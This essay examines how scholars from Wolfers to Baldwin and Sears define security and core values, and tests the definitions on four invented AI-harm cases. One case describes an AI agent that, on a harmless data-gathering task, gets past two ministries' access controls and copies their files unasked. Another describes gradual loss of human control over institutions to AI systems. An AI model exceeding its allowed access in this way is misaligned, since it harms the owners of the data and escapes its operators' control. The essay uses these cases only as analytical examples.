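# Core values and the definition of security: when harms from advanced AI count as security risks

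## Security as a low chance of damage to what is already valued

International relations scholars usually use "security" to mean the protection of acquired values, which are things that a state, group or person already has and wants to keep. Territory and self-government are the standard examples. Many writers reserve the word for the most important acquired values, called core values, and treat threats to anything less as a matter for ordinary policy.

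Politicians, researchers and AI companies now describe a wide range of possible harms from advanced AI (general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the current frontier of capability) as security risks. These harms range from ones that resemble war to ones that resemble bad administration. Deciding which of them count as security risks requires a definition of security. In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) found that writers on security often did not define it, and that those who did rarely argued for their definition.

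### What the label brings

Calling something a security matter can change how governments treat it. According to the Strauss Center's *National Security*, an overview from a research centre in Texas, US policymakers often use national security to decide which countries, issues and programmes get their attention, even though people rarely agree on what the phrase covers. Baldwin notes that over fifty years, appeals to security had been used to justify wars, the suspension of civil liberties and massive shifts of resources. Governments also cite security when they classify documents. Welch's *The Meaning of 'Security'* draws on Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde to explain that when speakers call something a security problem, they mean it is unusually acute, should come before other business, and warrants extraordinary effort and money, perhaps even a loosening of the normal rules of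 politics. The process by which an issue gains this status is called securitization.

The debate over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a system of locks and canals between the Great Lakes and the Atlantic, is an early example of the appeal of the word "security". The Seaway was plainly an economic project, but Wolfers (1952) recalled in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* that its defenders spoke mainly of its use for military defence in wartime, and some opponents answered that an enemy could attack it. He worried that a popular formula like "national security" lets everyone give his preferred policy an "attractive and possibly deceptive name". Anyone who now wants public money for data centres has the same reason to invoke security.

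If security is defined too broadly, governments can use emergency powers on problems that courts, regulators and parliaments handle well. Too narrow a definition leads governments to put routine business ahead of a grave harm because the harm does not look like an attack.

Harm is damage to anything of value, whether or not it concerns security. A threat is a possible source of damage. Scholars of strategy often use "threat" more narrowly, for a conditional commitment to punish someone who does not comply, but Baldwin sees no reason to follow them, since people ordinarily call epidemics, floods and droughts threats. A risk is a possible harm, and a security risk is one that also meets a test of security, though the same harm can meet one test but not another.

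### Four cases

Four invented cases make it easier to see how the tests differ.

Of these harms, the blackout is the most familiar kind. An attacker uses an AI model to break into the computers that run a country's electricity grid, and cuts power to the whole country for several days in winter.

A company gives an AI agent the harmless task of collecting figures on public contracts. The agent, a program that chooses its own steps as it works through a task on a computer, gets past the access controls of two ministries and copies their files. Nobody told it to do this, and the company learns of the intrusion from the ministries.

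In one scenario, firms and public offices hand work to AI systems over twenty years, starting with clerical jobs and later including hiring, budgets and much of the drafting of laws. Each step saves money, and most steps have public support. By the end, workers, voters and even ministers have little say in the institutions around them. This is accumulative harm, which is damage that builds up from many small changes with no single event behind it.

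In the lending case, a bank's AI model turns down applicants from an ethnic minority more often than other applicants with the same income and debts.

### Lippmann and Wolfers

Walter Lippmann was America's most influential newspaper columnist when he published *U.S. Foreign Policy: Shield of the Republic* in 1943. According to *American Classics*, an online guide from Classics of Strategy, he wanted the United States to balance its foreign commitments with its power and keep some power in reserve. Lippmann defined a commitment as an obligation abroad that the country might eventually have to go to war to meet, and power as the force it needed to prevent such a war or win it.

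The archived web page *National security* quotes Lippmann as writing that a nation has security when it need not give up its "legitimate interests" to avoid war, and can defend them by war if another state challenges it. Wolfers reports the same definition with "core values" in place of "legitimate interests". He introduces the sentence as Lippmann's own words, but without quotation marks. If the archived page quotes Lippmann correctly, "core values" is Wolfers's paraphrase, and writers who credit Lippmann with the phrase may be repeating Wolfers.

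The substitution matters because "legitimate" concerns whether a nation is entitled to a thing, while "core" concerns how much the thing means to it. A country can have good title to a minor fishing ground that means little to it, and it can hold dear a province that it stole. A smaller difference is that in the quoted version a nation either has security or lacks it, while in Wolfers's version it is secure "to the extent" that it meets the condition.

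Both versions count a harm as a security risk only if it could force a country to choose between giving way and going to war. The blackout qualifies if a state causes it to extract a concession. The other cases do not qualify, because an agent that nobody sent makes no demands, and a country has no enemy to fight when the harm comes from twenty years of office automation or from the lending policy of one of its own banks.

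Arnold Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, took up Lippmann's definition nine years later, when the phrase "national security" had acquired official standing. Ronald Steel, in a lecture series from the Strategic Studies Institute, a research body of the US Army War College, treated the National Security Act of 1947 as the intellectual revolution that moved the country from the concept of "defense" to "national security". Wolfers saw the change in everyday argument, where "the national interest" had meant economic welfare during the Depression but had come to mean security almost by default during the Cold War.

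*The Relevancy of Walter Lippmann for Arnold Wolfers' Understanding of Security* (Munteanu-Lucinescu-Casella, 2021) concludes that Wolfers set out to explain what Lippmann had left implicit and arrived, somewhat unintentionally, at a different view. One difference is that Wolfers dropped war from the central formula. He wrote that security in an objective sense is "the absence of threats to acquired values", and in a subjective sense is the absence of fear that someone will attack those values.

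Wolfers used the word "acquired" because security, for him, concerns keeping what one already has. He distinguished leaders who seek security from those who want something new and will accept greater insecurity to get it, such as conquerors and idealists who would go to war to free other peoples. If a country hopes AI will double its income and this doesn't happen, the country may be disappointed, but it hasn't lost any security.

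The lending case is harder because it depends on how the bank's human loan officers treated applicants before the model was used. If they treated applicants alike, minority applicants have lost fair treatment, which is an acquired value. If they discriminated as much as the model does, the injustice is just as great, but minority applicants have not lost an acquired value, unless one counts a legal right to equal treatment, which they may have had even though it was not honored in practice.

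Wolfers drew his distinction between objective and subjective security from diplomatic experience. After the First World War, France asked for extra guarantees, saying it was in exceptional danger. Other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective evaluation. Wolfers thought that hindsight could sometimes settle such a dispute, but that nobody could objectively measure the chance of a future attack. Objective security therefore refers to the actual state of danger, whatever anyone believes about it, but every estimate of that danger is a judgement. He suspected that the most fearful nations would be those that had recently been attacked and those that had long been safe and suddenly were not.

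The break-in shows how being secure differs from feeling secure. Until somebody reads the access logs, officials in both ministries feel secure but are not. A false rumour that an AI system had got into the grid would make people feel insecure when they were in fact secure.

Welch puts the objective sense first because the subjective sense depends on it. "Feeling secure" means believing, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, but no description of a state of mind amounts to being secure. Most passengers on the *Titanic* thought the ship unsinkable, and people commonly underestimate the safety of air travel. A government that budgeted according to how secure people felt would spend money on unfounded fears and might neglect things that were in real danger. Baldwin is more accommodating and lets a researcher who cares about fear list peace of mind among the values at stake. That seems workable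 as long as the researcher does so openly, because the policies that calm people may be entirely different from those that protect them.

The distinction is even harder to maintain for harms without precedent. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases of societies losing their institutions to AI. Any probability given for the loss of influence is therefore a judgement, and two careful people may differ widely.

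Wolfers thought the phrase "national security" had meaning, but that using it "without specifications" caused too much confusion for policy advice or scholarship. In 1919, for example, France sought protection from Germany through lasting military superiority, while President Woodrow Wilson sought it through fair and conciliatory treatment that would remove Germany's reasons to attack again. Both were security policies, so a statesman who resolves to put security first still does not know which to choose or how far to pursue it. Wolfers argued that every increment of security requires sacrificing something else of value, and that at some point the gain no longer makes up for the sacrifice. He therefore asked anyone who appeals to national security to state how much of it the nation should seek and by what means.

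### Baldwin's revision

Baldwin kept most of this definition but found the phrase "absence of threats" ambiguous. He proposed instead that security is "a low probability of damage to acquired values".

He explained the change by contrasting invasions with earthquakes. A state that fears invasion adopts a policy of deterrence to make an attack less likely. A state that fears earthquakes adopts building codes, which do not change the chance of an earthquake but lower the chance of damage when one comes. Building codes therefore make the state much more secure if security means a low probability of damage, but not if it means the absence of threats, because the threat of an earthquake remains.

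The chance of damage from an event is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it does damage if it happens. Suppose a country faces a 10 per cent chance in a given year of a serious AI-assisted attack on its grid, and such an attack would cause a blackout half the time. The chance of a blackout from such an attack is then 5 per cent. Deterrence that halves the chance of an attack would reduce this to 2.5 per cent, as would better isolation of the control systems if it halves the attacker's chance of success.

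It is hard to fully accept Baldwin's claim that his wording did not significantly change Wolfers's meaning. Wolfers tied objective security to whether others have aggressive intentions, which earthquakes do not involve. Baldwin's wording also covers the break-in, where no person meant any harm, and the loss of influence, where most people meant well. Whether a security threat should have an enemy behind it is a separate dispute.

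The formula also omits the size of the damage and includes only its probability. An hour without electricity and a month without it both count as damage. Welch, who defines security as "an objective condition of relative safety from harm", names several ways to secure a thing: preventing or deterring the threat, keeping it at bay, shielding the thing from immediate harm, toughening it, and restoring it afterwards. On a strict reading, restoration fits awkwardly with Baldwin's wording. A grid operator who can restart the network in three hours instead of three weeks has not made a blackout less likely, but few people would deny that the country is safer.

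### Seven specifications

Wolfers had asked for specifications, and Baldwin drew up a list of seven. The examples in the table are invented.

| Question | What the answer fixes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | The person, state or other group whose values are at stake | In the lending case, the minority applicants, or the bank, or the state |
| For which values? | What the group has and wants to keep | In the loss of influence, citizens' control over public institutions |
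| How much security? | The level of protection that the group seeks | A grid operator aims for less than a 1 per cent chance of a national blackout in any year |
| From what threats? | The possible sources of damage | An AI agent that exceeds its instructions, or a spy who steers one |
| By what means? | The policies that lower the chance of damage | Manual controls at power stations, limits on what an agent can reach, or retaliation against attackers |
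| At what cost? | The other goals that the group gives up | Ministries bar AI agents from their networks and answer citizens more slowly |
| In what time period? | The span over which the group counts damage | Handing budgets to AI systems looks harmless over one year and may not over twenty |

Baldwin considered the first two questions, for whom and for which values, enough to define security. To understand a scientific claim about security, readers usually also need some indication of how much security is in question and against which threats. To compare policies, they also need to know the means, the costs and the time period. Baldwin did not expect writers to answer every question each time they use the word, and he allowed broad answers as well as narrow ones.

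The idea that security comes in degrees has met the most resistance. General Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin cites, insisted that a nation is either secure or insecure. Baldwin answers that nobody can have absolute security, so a state with limited resources must decide how much is enough, and that economists have long dealt with such decisions. Welch agrees and points to the international standards for information security, which reflect expert judgement about the minimum acceptable protection. Better protection exists, but most organisations would find it too costly.

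A policy that improves security in the short term can be a poor choice over a longer period. In Baldwin's example, a household may protect itself from its neighbours this year with a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun, but over a longer period it may do better to befriend them. Similarly, a ministry that has just found a break-in can disconnect its network the same night, but it cannot run a tax system offline for ten years. Over that span, an agreement with AI developers on how they test and restrain their agents might protect the ministry's files better.

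Baldwin's complaint about loose talk of threats also applies to the phrase "the AI threat to national security". He noted that during the Cold War people spoke of the "Communist threat" without making clear whether they meant an ideological, economic or military one, so they could not argue sensibly about its size. With AI, one speaker may mean the blackout and another the loss of influence, and evidence about grid defences will not change the second speaker's view of the threat.

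Baldwin's definition can cover all four cases once we specify whose security, which values and what time period it refers to. The blackout is a security risk for a country that values its power supply, and the break-in is one for ministries that value the confidentiality of their files. Citizens who now have a say in their institutions can count the erosion of that say as a security risk if they look twenty years ahead. Minority borrowers can count the lending model as a security risk if they already had fair access to credit.

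Baldwin warned that a definition this broad is almost no help in telling one policy goal from another. If security covers threats to all of a state's acquired values, it becomes, in his view, nearly a synonym for national welfare. Many writers avoid this problem by counting only core values. Baldwin rejects that solution because he thinks it prejudges how much security is worth.

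## What makes a value a core value

Limiting security to core values only helps if people can tell which values are core. Writers on security have used at least four tests. One counts only the minimum that every state defends. Another counts whatever a state pursues no matter what it must give up. A third counts whatever people must have before they can enjoy anything else. For a fourth, historians can read government papers to find out what officials chose to defend. The tests often give different results for the same value, and each handles some hard example poorly.

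### The minimum that every state defends

Wolfers observed in 1952 that peoples all over the world were making sacrifices for "minimum national core values", by which he meant national independence and territorial integrity. The main attraction of this list is that it rests on behaviour. If every state makes sacrifices to keep the same two things, an outsider can call them core without deciding what states ought to care about.

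Wolfers did not think the list was fixed, however. States add values to it when they are safe. While nobody threatened the independence or territory of the United States, its government could worry mainly about its citizens' foreign investments and markets, and Britain once extended its concern to large and vaguely defined "regions of special interest". States also drop values from the list. Colonies had once counted as national territory, yet Wolfers saw little sign that Britain was strengthening the defences of Hong Kong. The Czechs, he wrote, "lifted no finger" to protect their independence against the Soviet Union. Many West Europeans were arguing that rearmament was not worth it because it would destroy too much of what they cherished, even though national independence was obviously at stake.

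The West Europeans are the strongest counterexample to the list, because they accepted that independence was at stake but denied that it outranked everything else. In the Hong Kong case, a defender of the list could say that the British had stopped regarding Hong Kong as part of their nation. The Czech example is difficult to interpret, because people may prize their independence and still not fight when they expect to lose.

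Their position makes sense if independence is a means to something else. Wolfers described an older tradition, going back to Machiavelli, that placed the prince, state or nation above all other values and treated its protection as an end in itself. He contrasted this with a view long influential in the United States, that national security is worth having because it protects individual liberty. Some opponents of rearmament took that view further and said that preventing a Russian conquest was useless if the war killed much of the population and destroyed most of the cities. Wolfers himself saw excellent arguments that American independence was worth almost any sacrifice, as long as no other community could offer the same order, justice, peace and liberty. But he insisted that anyone who holds this view must argue for it when others question it.

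If independence matters because of what it protects, then there is at least as much reason to call the things it protects core values. Adding them makes the list longer, and people agree much less about what belongs on it.

### Values that states pursue whatever the cost

Baldwin quotes a 1990 article in which the historian Melvyn Leffler described core values as "interests that are pursued notwithstanding the costs incurred". This gives a clear test in principle, because one could observe which interests a state keeps pursuing as the required sacrifices grow. Baldwin replies that a rational policymaker has no such interests, because "Costs always matter."

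Wolfers had already gathered evidence on this point. He recalled heated parliamentary debates over arms spending in which nobody doubted that more arms would bring more security, but governments still didn't buy them because of taxes, lost social benefits or plain discomfort. He also knew of no country that had started a preventive war for the sake of security, unless Hitler's attacks on his neighbours count, although there must have been times when such a war would have made a country safer. His explanation was that people experience security efforts as a burden, so nations tend to keep them at the lowest level that seems adequate.

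The early Cold War is a hard example for the cost test, because one would expect the United States to have defended its core values then whatever the expense. *Introduction to the Roundtable on Melvyn Leffler, Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism* (Ahlberg, 2018) summarises four historians' reviews of Leffler's collected essays. One reviewer, Chester Pach, singles out an essay on the late 1940s, when President Truman strictly limited defence spending and officials fought over military budgets and missions. Leffler argued there that austerity encourages creative thinking about national security more often than abundance does. The collection, *Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism*, stresses the competing priorities that forced policymakers into "agonizing trade-offs".

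Those trade-offs are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "notwithstanding the costs". Perhaps the phrase describes how officials feel: bound to protect something, without first asking whether it is worth the money. Officials could plausibly feel this way, but that wouldn't distinguish core values from other values, because most political causes have supporters who feel the same way.

### Preconditions of everything else

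Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that life without security would be "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Kenneth Waltz, a founder of the neorealist theory of world politics, made a similar claim about states, which he said exist in anarchy because no authority stands above them. "In anarchy, security is the highest end", he wrote, because only states that are assured of survival can pursue goals such as tranquility, profit and power. Baldwin calls this the prime value approach, the view that security comes first because people cannot enjoy prosperity or freedom without it.

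Hobbes asked what life would be like without security. Baldwin tests the argument by asking the same question about breathable air, drinkable water, salt, food, shelter and clothing. Life without any one of these would be about as bad as life without security, so each could plausibly come first, and the test doesn't rank them.

It also confuses needing some of a thing with needing as much of it as possible. A glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. Prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they gave up some of that safety whenever they went out for food, water or adventure, which they presumably valued more at the time. Settlers often pass over a secure mountain-top for lower ground with more food and water. Even a society in desperate danger spends some of its resources on food, clothing and housing.

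Waltz's version also leaves unclear what has to survive. Waltz defined states by the functions they perform, which include providing food, housing and transport as well as making laws and defending the country. Survival could mean keeping all of these functions going, which would cover nearly everything a government does, or only some of them, in which case somebody has to choose which. A state also can't make its survival certain, so one that waited for certainty would never turn to its other goals.

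Wolfers notes that survival has rarely been at stake, especially for major powers, and that nations have mostly worried about keeping other things, such as rank, respect, material possessions and special privileges. A strict precondition test would therefore exclude much of what governments have called security policy.

Baldwin accepts that a certain minimum of security is necessary to sustain life, just as a minimum of water is. The precondition test can identify this minimum, without which little else is possible, but it gives no reason to put security first once a country has reached it.

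### What officials chose to defend

Leffler's later work suggests a different approach, in which the historian takes the list of core values from the government of the day. In an essay excerpted in *Major Problems in American Foreign Relations*, he defines national security policy as the decisions and actions that officials deem imperative "to protect domestic core values from external threats". He asks historians to study how the American government settles on its core values as closely as they study how it perceives dangers abroad. He avoids the phrase "vital interests" because it sounds too material. In his account, American core values usually combine material self-interest with the defence of territory, political institutions and an organising ideology such as liberal capitalism.

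This list is longer than Wolfers's, and Leffler's own research shows how a historian can draw one up from evidence instead of assuming what officials valued. For a 1984 article on the years 1945 to 1948, he studied American military records and found that officials wanted a worldwide system of bases, strategic dominance in the Western Hemisphere and a balance of power in Eurasia. According to Pach's review in Ahlberg's roundtable, Leffler traced these aims to lessons that officials believed they had learned from the Second World War rather than to hostile Soviet actions.

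The same example shows the limits of the method. The records show that officials wanted overseas bases, but hardly anyone values a base for its own sake, so the historian still has to work out what the bases were meant to protect. The officials may not have agreed on that. Leffler found such disagreement in an earlier study of US policy on its allies' war debts between 1921 and 1923. The policy came out of "uneasy compromises between hostile branches of government", and a compromise may not match anyone's ranking of values.

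Officials can also misjudge threats. Leffler cites Nancy Mitchell's finding that German imperial actions were far less threatening than Americans believed at the time. He therefore asks historians to distinguish real threats from perceived ones, although he admits that they often find it harder to agree on the real ones. Historians cannot check values in the same way, because they can establish from the papers that officials cared about something, but not that they ought to have.

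Pach finds Leffler's definition vague and the advice that comes with it useful but obvious. Leffler answers that the ambiguity is a strength, because national security is a fluid concept. That is a fair answer for a historian, who can leave the list of core values open and fill it in from the archives. It is less useful to a government that has to decide whether a new kind of harm from AI is a security matter. The government cannot find the answer in the archives, because they will not contain its decision until it has made one.

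### Baldwin's case against core values

Baldwin objects to limiting security to core values, whichever test people use to identify them. He argues that anyone who separates core from non-core values has to justify where they draw the line. The four tests are attempts to do this, and each puts the line in a different place.

Baldwin argues that if core values are always more important than other values, nobody can justify spending anything on the others, because perfect security is unattainable. A state can always make its independence safer by forming another alliance or buying another weapon, so if it always puts independence first, it will never have money left for schools and parks.

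Baldwin's remaining objection is that calling a value core settles in advance how much its security is worth. He thinks people should find that out by comparing the benefits of extra security with the benefits of using the same resources elsewhere. He draws on the political theorist Felix Oppenheim, who held that the definition of a concept should not settle questions that researchers ought to investigate. If security issues are important by definition, no security threat can be minor, and a navy that gets its new frigates classed as a security matter has won much of the argument for funding them before anyone considers other uses for the money.

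This position departs from common usage, although Oppenheim also held that concepts should stay reasonably close to ordinary language. Baldwin acknowledges that people may commonly equate security issues with important ones, but he accepts the departure because English has plenty of other labels for important things, such as "urgent" and "high priority".

### The marginal value approach

Baldwin's alternative treats security as one goal among many that compete for scarce resources. He assumes it has diminishing returns, so each addition to it is worth less than the one before. A government should keep spending on security only while the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere. The right amount differs between countries and periods because it depends on how much security a country needs and how much it already has.

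In an invented example of this rule, a country has a budget of 100 and could lose something worth 1,000 in the same units. If it spends nothing on protection, the chance of the loss is 10 per cent. If it spends *x*, the chance falls to 0.10·e^(−x/20), so every 20 units of spending cut the chance to about 37 per cent of its previous level. Each unit it does not spend on protection brings one unit of value elsewhere.

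The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its chance, or 100·e^(−x/20). The next unit of spending reduces this by 5·e^(−x/20), which is 5 at the start and falls as spending rises. The country should stop when the reduction reaches 1, because further spending would do more good elsewhere. This happens when e^(−x/20) equals 1/5, so *x* is 20 ln 5, or about 32. The chance of the loss is then 2 per cent.

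| Spending on protection | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Expected loss that the next unit prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 36.8 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 20.2 | 52.2 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 65.0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 100.7 | 0.03 |

A country that gave this value strict priority would spend all 100 units and bring the chance down to about 0.07 per cent. The last 68 units would reduce the expected loss by only about 19. The spending and the remaining expected loss would together be slightly more than the expected loss with no protection.

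Under the marginal rule, a value can still be enormously important. If the possible loss were 10,000, the country should spend about 78 and accept a 0.2 per cent chance of that loss. If the loss were nearly 30,000, it should spend the entire budget. The rule excludes only the idea that any gain in a value's safety, however small, is worth any sacrifice.

Under the marginal rule, how much to spend on protecting a value depends on how far the spending lowers the chance of loss, as well as on how bad the loss would be. If resistance would hardly have changed the outcome for Wolfers's Czechs, the rule would justify little resistance, however much they loved their independence. A weak defence is therefore poor evidence that a people does not value what it failed to defend.

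The main difficulty with the rule is finding the numbers. Raising the possible loss from 1,000 to 10,000 more than doubled the recommended spending, and nobody can look up what a country's independence is worth. A defender of core values could say that choosing that figure involves the same old argument about which values matter most. Even so, if a government has to write down a figure, its critics have something specific to dispute.

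Protection may also require giving up more than money. Nyman (2016), in *What is the value of security?*, argues that security has no inherent value and that researchers should judge particular security practices in context. Baldwin would agree that the value of security varies, but he means that it depends on how much security a country already has, whereas Nyman is concerned with what security practices do to political life. Some scholars in that debate warn that treating an issue as a security matter narrows choice and hands power to a smaller elite. If a government protected its power grid by reading everyone's messages, the spending column in the table would omit the loss of privacy. The marginal approach can include such losses if the people applying it identify them.

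### Two replies to Baldwin

Someone can accept the marginal rule for budgets and still use core values to decide which risks get attention first. A hospital's emergency department sees patients with chest pain before patients with sprained ankles, but the hospital does not spend its whole budget on heart care. Similarly, a government could decide to send any possible loss above 500 straight to its most senior ministers. They would then consider the loss of 1,000 in the example first, but they could still decide to spend 32 on it.

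A government could also give a core value priority only up to a fixed level of safety. In the example, keeping the chance of loss below 1 per cent would cost about 46 and leave 54 for everything else. The total cost, as measured in the table, would be 56, which is slightly worse than the marginal rule's 52 but far better than the total under strict priority. Baldwin could reasonably ask why the limit should be 1 per cent and not 2. Legislators might still prefer a fixed limit because they can check it more easily than an estimate of marginal value.

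Baldwin's argument about spending therefore refutes only the view that core values come first at every level of safety. His complaint about prejudging is also weaker than it looks. Someone who calls a value core is saying that losing it would be very bad, which does not settle how much a small reduction in the chance of losing it is worth. Baldwin's example of the glass of water depends on the same distinction. His complaint applies better to politicians who move from "this is a core value" to "this programme deserves the money" without further argument.

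The other reply is that a concept covering every acquired value cannot distinguish security from other concerns. Baldwin concedes most of this when he warns against broad definitions. He adds in a footnote that even the broadest version distinguishes protecting what a nation has from acquiring more, and national interests from those of smaller or larger groups. He proposes naming the value in question each time. "Security of the electricity supply" is narrow enough to be useful, and it implies no ranking of the electricity supply against schools.

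That works well for an analyst comparing two programmes, but less well for a legislature deciding what an intelligence agency may investigate, because a law has to cover cases that nobody has thought of yet. The legislature has to select some values and leave out others, but it can meet Baldwin's demand to justify the selection.

### The four cases

The table applies each test to the value at stake in the four invented cases.

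| Value at stake | Does every state defend it? | Do its defenders accept any cost? | Does everything else depend on it? | Have officials chosen to defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply, in the blackout | Not as such, though a state could use a blackout to threaten independence | No, because grid operators accept some chance of failure | Much of daily life does | Yes, if the government has planned and paid for its protection |
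| Confidential files, in the break-in | No, unless the files expose the country's defences | No, because the ministries keep their files on networks | No | It depends on how officials had classified the files |
| Citizens' say in their institutions, in the loss of influence | Only if independence includes self-rule | No, because people gave it up step by step to save money | Arguably, over the long run | Probably not |
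| Fair access to credit, in the lending case | No | Perhaps, where the law forbids discrimination outright | Only some of the applicants' other goods do | Only if the state treats equal treatment as part of its political identity |

Electricity best meets the precondition test, because water pumps, hospitals and payment systems need it. It is much like the air and water in Baldwin's reply to Hobbes. But several days without power would interrupt most other goods without destroying them. A country that can restart its grid still has its laws, territory and nearly all of its wealth.

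Fair access to credit does surprisingly well on the cost test. The law flatly bans lenders from turning borrowers away because of their ethnicity, however profitable discrimination would be, so equal treatment is closer to being beyond price than anything in the grid operator's budget. Yet few people would call a bank's lending policy a security matter. This counts against the cost test, because people can refuse to trade away a right that has nothing to do with security.

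The loss of influence shows that "national independence", in Wolfers's short list, is ambiguous. It can mean freedom from foreign rule, which a country still has when its own firms supply the AI systems in its offices. It can also mean that a people governs itself, and in that sense the country has lost much of its independence without any foreign involvement. Leffler's list avoids the ambiguity because it names political institutions separately.

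His method would still be hard to apply to this case. Ministers' papers from the twenty years would mention savings, shorter queues and popular support, but no decision to defend the voters' say, because no single step seemed to endanger it. A historian who read the papers afterwards could not tell from them whether the country had never regarded self-government as a core value or whether nobody had noticed it was being lost.

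## Whose core values count

Core values are always somebody's values. Security scholars call the thing whose security is at issue the referent object, and their choice of referent object can decide whether a harm counts as a security risk. A winter blackout of several days may kill people who depend on electric heating, yet leave the state about as secure as before, with its borders, army and constitution untouched.

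Most writers choose the state, the individual or humanity.

### The state

Welch (2022) notes in *State Security* that the state has been the primary referent object, or thing to be secured, throughout the history of the field of International Relations. The usual argument for giving the state this role goes back to Hobbes. Daase (2010) explains in *National, Societal, and Human Security* that the early modern state came to guarantee its citizens' safety but had no guarantor of its own. After the Second World War, realists such as Hans Morgenthau and John Herz concluded that states must help themselves and that their first duty is to ensure the nation's survival.

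In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver gives another reason to put the state first. If a state stops being sovereign, its other political questions become irrelevant, so it has to deal with threats to its sovereignty before anything else. He would test a proposed security problem by asking whether it determines "whether the state is to be or not to be". This test applies regardless of the means used. Armies used to be the usual way to overturn another country's political order, but economic pressure that did the same would be just as much a security problem.

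Of the four invented cases, the blackout passes this test only if an attacker uses it to break the government's will. The break-in and the bank's lending policy do not endanger the state's existence. The loss of influence is less clear, because Wæver also describes a security problem as something that can undercut the political order within a state. Twenty years of handing decisions to AI systems might do that, although he expects such a threat to be rapid or dramatic.

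Wæver's argument shows that people need some political order that can make decisions and protect them, but not that they need the particular state they have. Daase points out that John Locke and Immanuel Kant treated the state as a means of keeping the public safe. In *Security*, Welch finds no inherent reason to prefer the modern state to other forms of political community, though he thinks it suits present conditions better than world government or the other usual alternatives. He adds that a state worth securing may have a government that is not worth securing, because some regimes undermine the purpose of having a state. A dictator who uses AI surveillance to find and jail his critics makes his regime more secure and its citizens less secure.

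### The individual

The tension between a state's security and its citizens' security is old. Daase quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote in 1792 that the security of both the citizens and the state must be preserved. In the 1970s, liberal theorists argued that security policy should serve society, meaning a body of citizens who live in safety and freedom and can become more prosperous. After the Cold War, advocates of human security went further and made the individual the referent object.

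The United Nations Development Programme gave this idea its best-known form in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. The report distinguished seven kinds of human security, which Welch also discusses: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. A country with well-defended borders can still kill its people or let them starve. The approach rests on the argument that human beings matter in themselves and states do not, so human rights should come first when they conflict with a state's rights.

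All four cases look different when judged by the core values of individuals. The blackout threatens people's health, whatever its effect on the government. The loss of influence threatens their political security, and the lending model threatens the economic security of the applicants it turns down. Even the break-in could matter to individuals if the copied files contained their medical records.

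Welch thinks this list is too broad. He would limit human security to basic needs, and he argues that the term makes sense only for individuals, which fits badly with the UN's category of community security. Under his version, heating and hospital care during the blackout would count, but a refused loan usually would not.

Ken Booth, a British scholar of security, defended a much broader view in 1991. In a passage that Welch quotes in *The Meaning of 'Security'*, Booth defines emancipation as freeing people from constraints that stop them doing what they would freely choose to do, such as war, poverty, poor education and political oppression. He concludes that security and emancipation are "two sides of the same coin", and that emancipation produces true security while power and order do not.

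Under Wolfers's definition, whether the lending case counts as a security risk depends on whether the bank discriminated before it used the model. For Booth, this history does not matter, because discrimination constrains the applicants whether it is new or old. But to reach this result, he gives up the idea that security means keeping what one already has.

Welch replies that Booth has confused security with one of its causes. Emancipation may produce security in some circumstances, but "effects are not their own causes", and freedom and security are different things. An applicant who gets a loan is freer, because she can do something she could not do before, but in one respect less secure, because she can now lose her house if she fails to repay it. Welch seems right about the concepts, although Booth could still argue that emancipation matters more than security.

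Daase argues that human security also supports a general moral duty to protect people abroad, by military force if necessary, but does not settle who may claim to provide security for others or who decides when force is legitimate. He thinks its political promise far exceeds what states and international organisations are willing and able to deliver. He also argues that citizens demand this wider kind of security only after the state has met its own basic security needs. If he is right, human security depends in practice on state security, which its advocates want to give lower priority.

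### Humanity

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears argued that both frameworks have serious limitations when a danger threatens everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework with humankind as its referent object. It covers threats that come from human actions and could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his work, lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across a broad range of mental tasks) as risks of this kind.

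Human security may not fully cover extinction, even though extinction would kill every individual. If the chance of human extinction were 1 in 10,000 each year, someone thinking only about her own safety could reasonably worry more about heart disease. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and it is not obvious how to account for that in a policy that protects people one by one.

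National security directs each government to protect its own country, and Sears warned that applying it could make threats to humanity worse. He argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that humanity's capacity to destroy itself overturns established truths about security and survival. For example, an arsenal that once made a country safer may now be large enough to end civilisation, including in the country that built it. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) develops existential security as an alternative to national security and treats humanity as a single group that deserves to survive.

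Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome Sears's attempt but distrust its referent object, humanity. People who spoke in the name of humanity or civilisation have in the past excluded others as "savages" and classed them with nature. Talk of a single humanity can also hide how unequally people contribute to extreme risks and are exposed to them. Hobson and Corry mainly fear that a powerful group will present its own interests as those of the species. They see a warning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", an argument about dangerous technologies, because they think it leads towards surveillance of the whole planet.

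These are good reasons to ask who decides what humanity needs, but they do not show that humanity has nothing to lose. Governments also claim to speak for whole nations, often wrongly, and few people conclude that nations have no security. But citizens can sometimes vote such a government out or take it to court, while nobody can vote out a self-appointed guardian of humanity.

### Welch's ranking

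Welch asks what is worth securing before he asks how to secure it. He distinguishes intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, from extrinsic value, which it has through its connection to something else. He argues that a thing can be worth securing only if it has intrinsic value or helps cause something that does. He thinks we can be highly confident, without relying on religious doctrine or controversial metaphysics, that three things have intrinsic value. They appear to be happiness, pleasure and love, based on the index of his book.

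A government can secure happiness only indirectly, by protecting things that help bring it about, so security policy always concerns things with extrinsic value. This applies to people as well, since Welch denies that individual human beings or humanity as a whole have intrinsic value. He also sees no reason to think that the three things that do have intrinsic value are unique to humans, so the interests of other animals count too.

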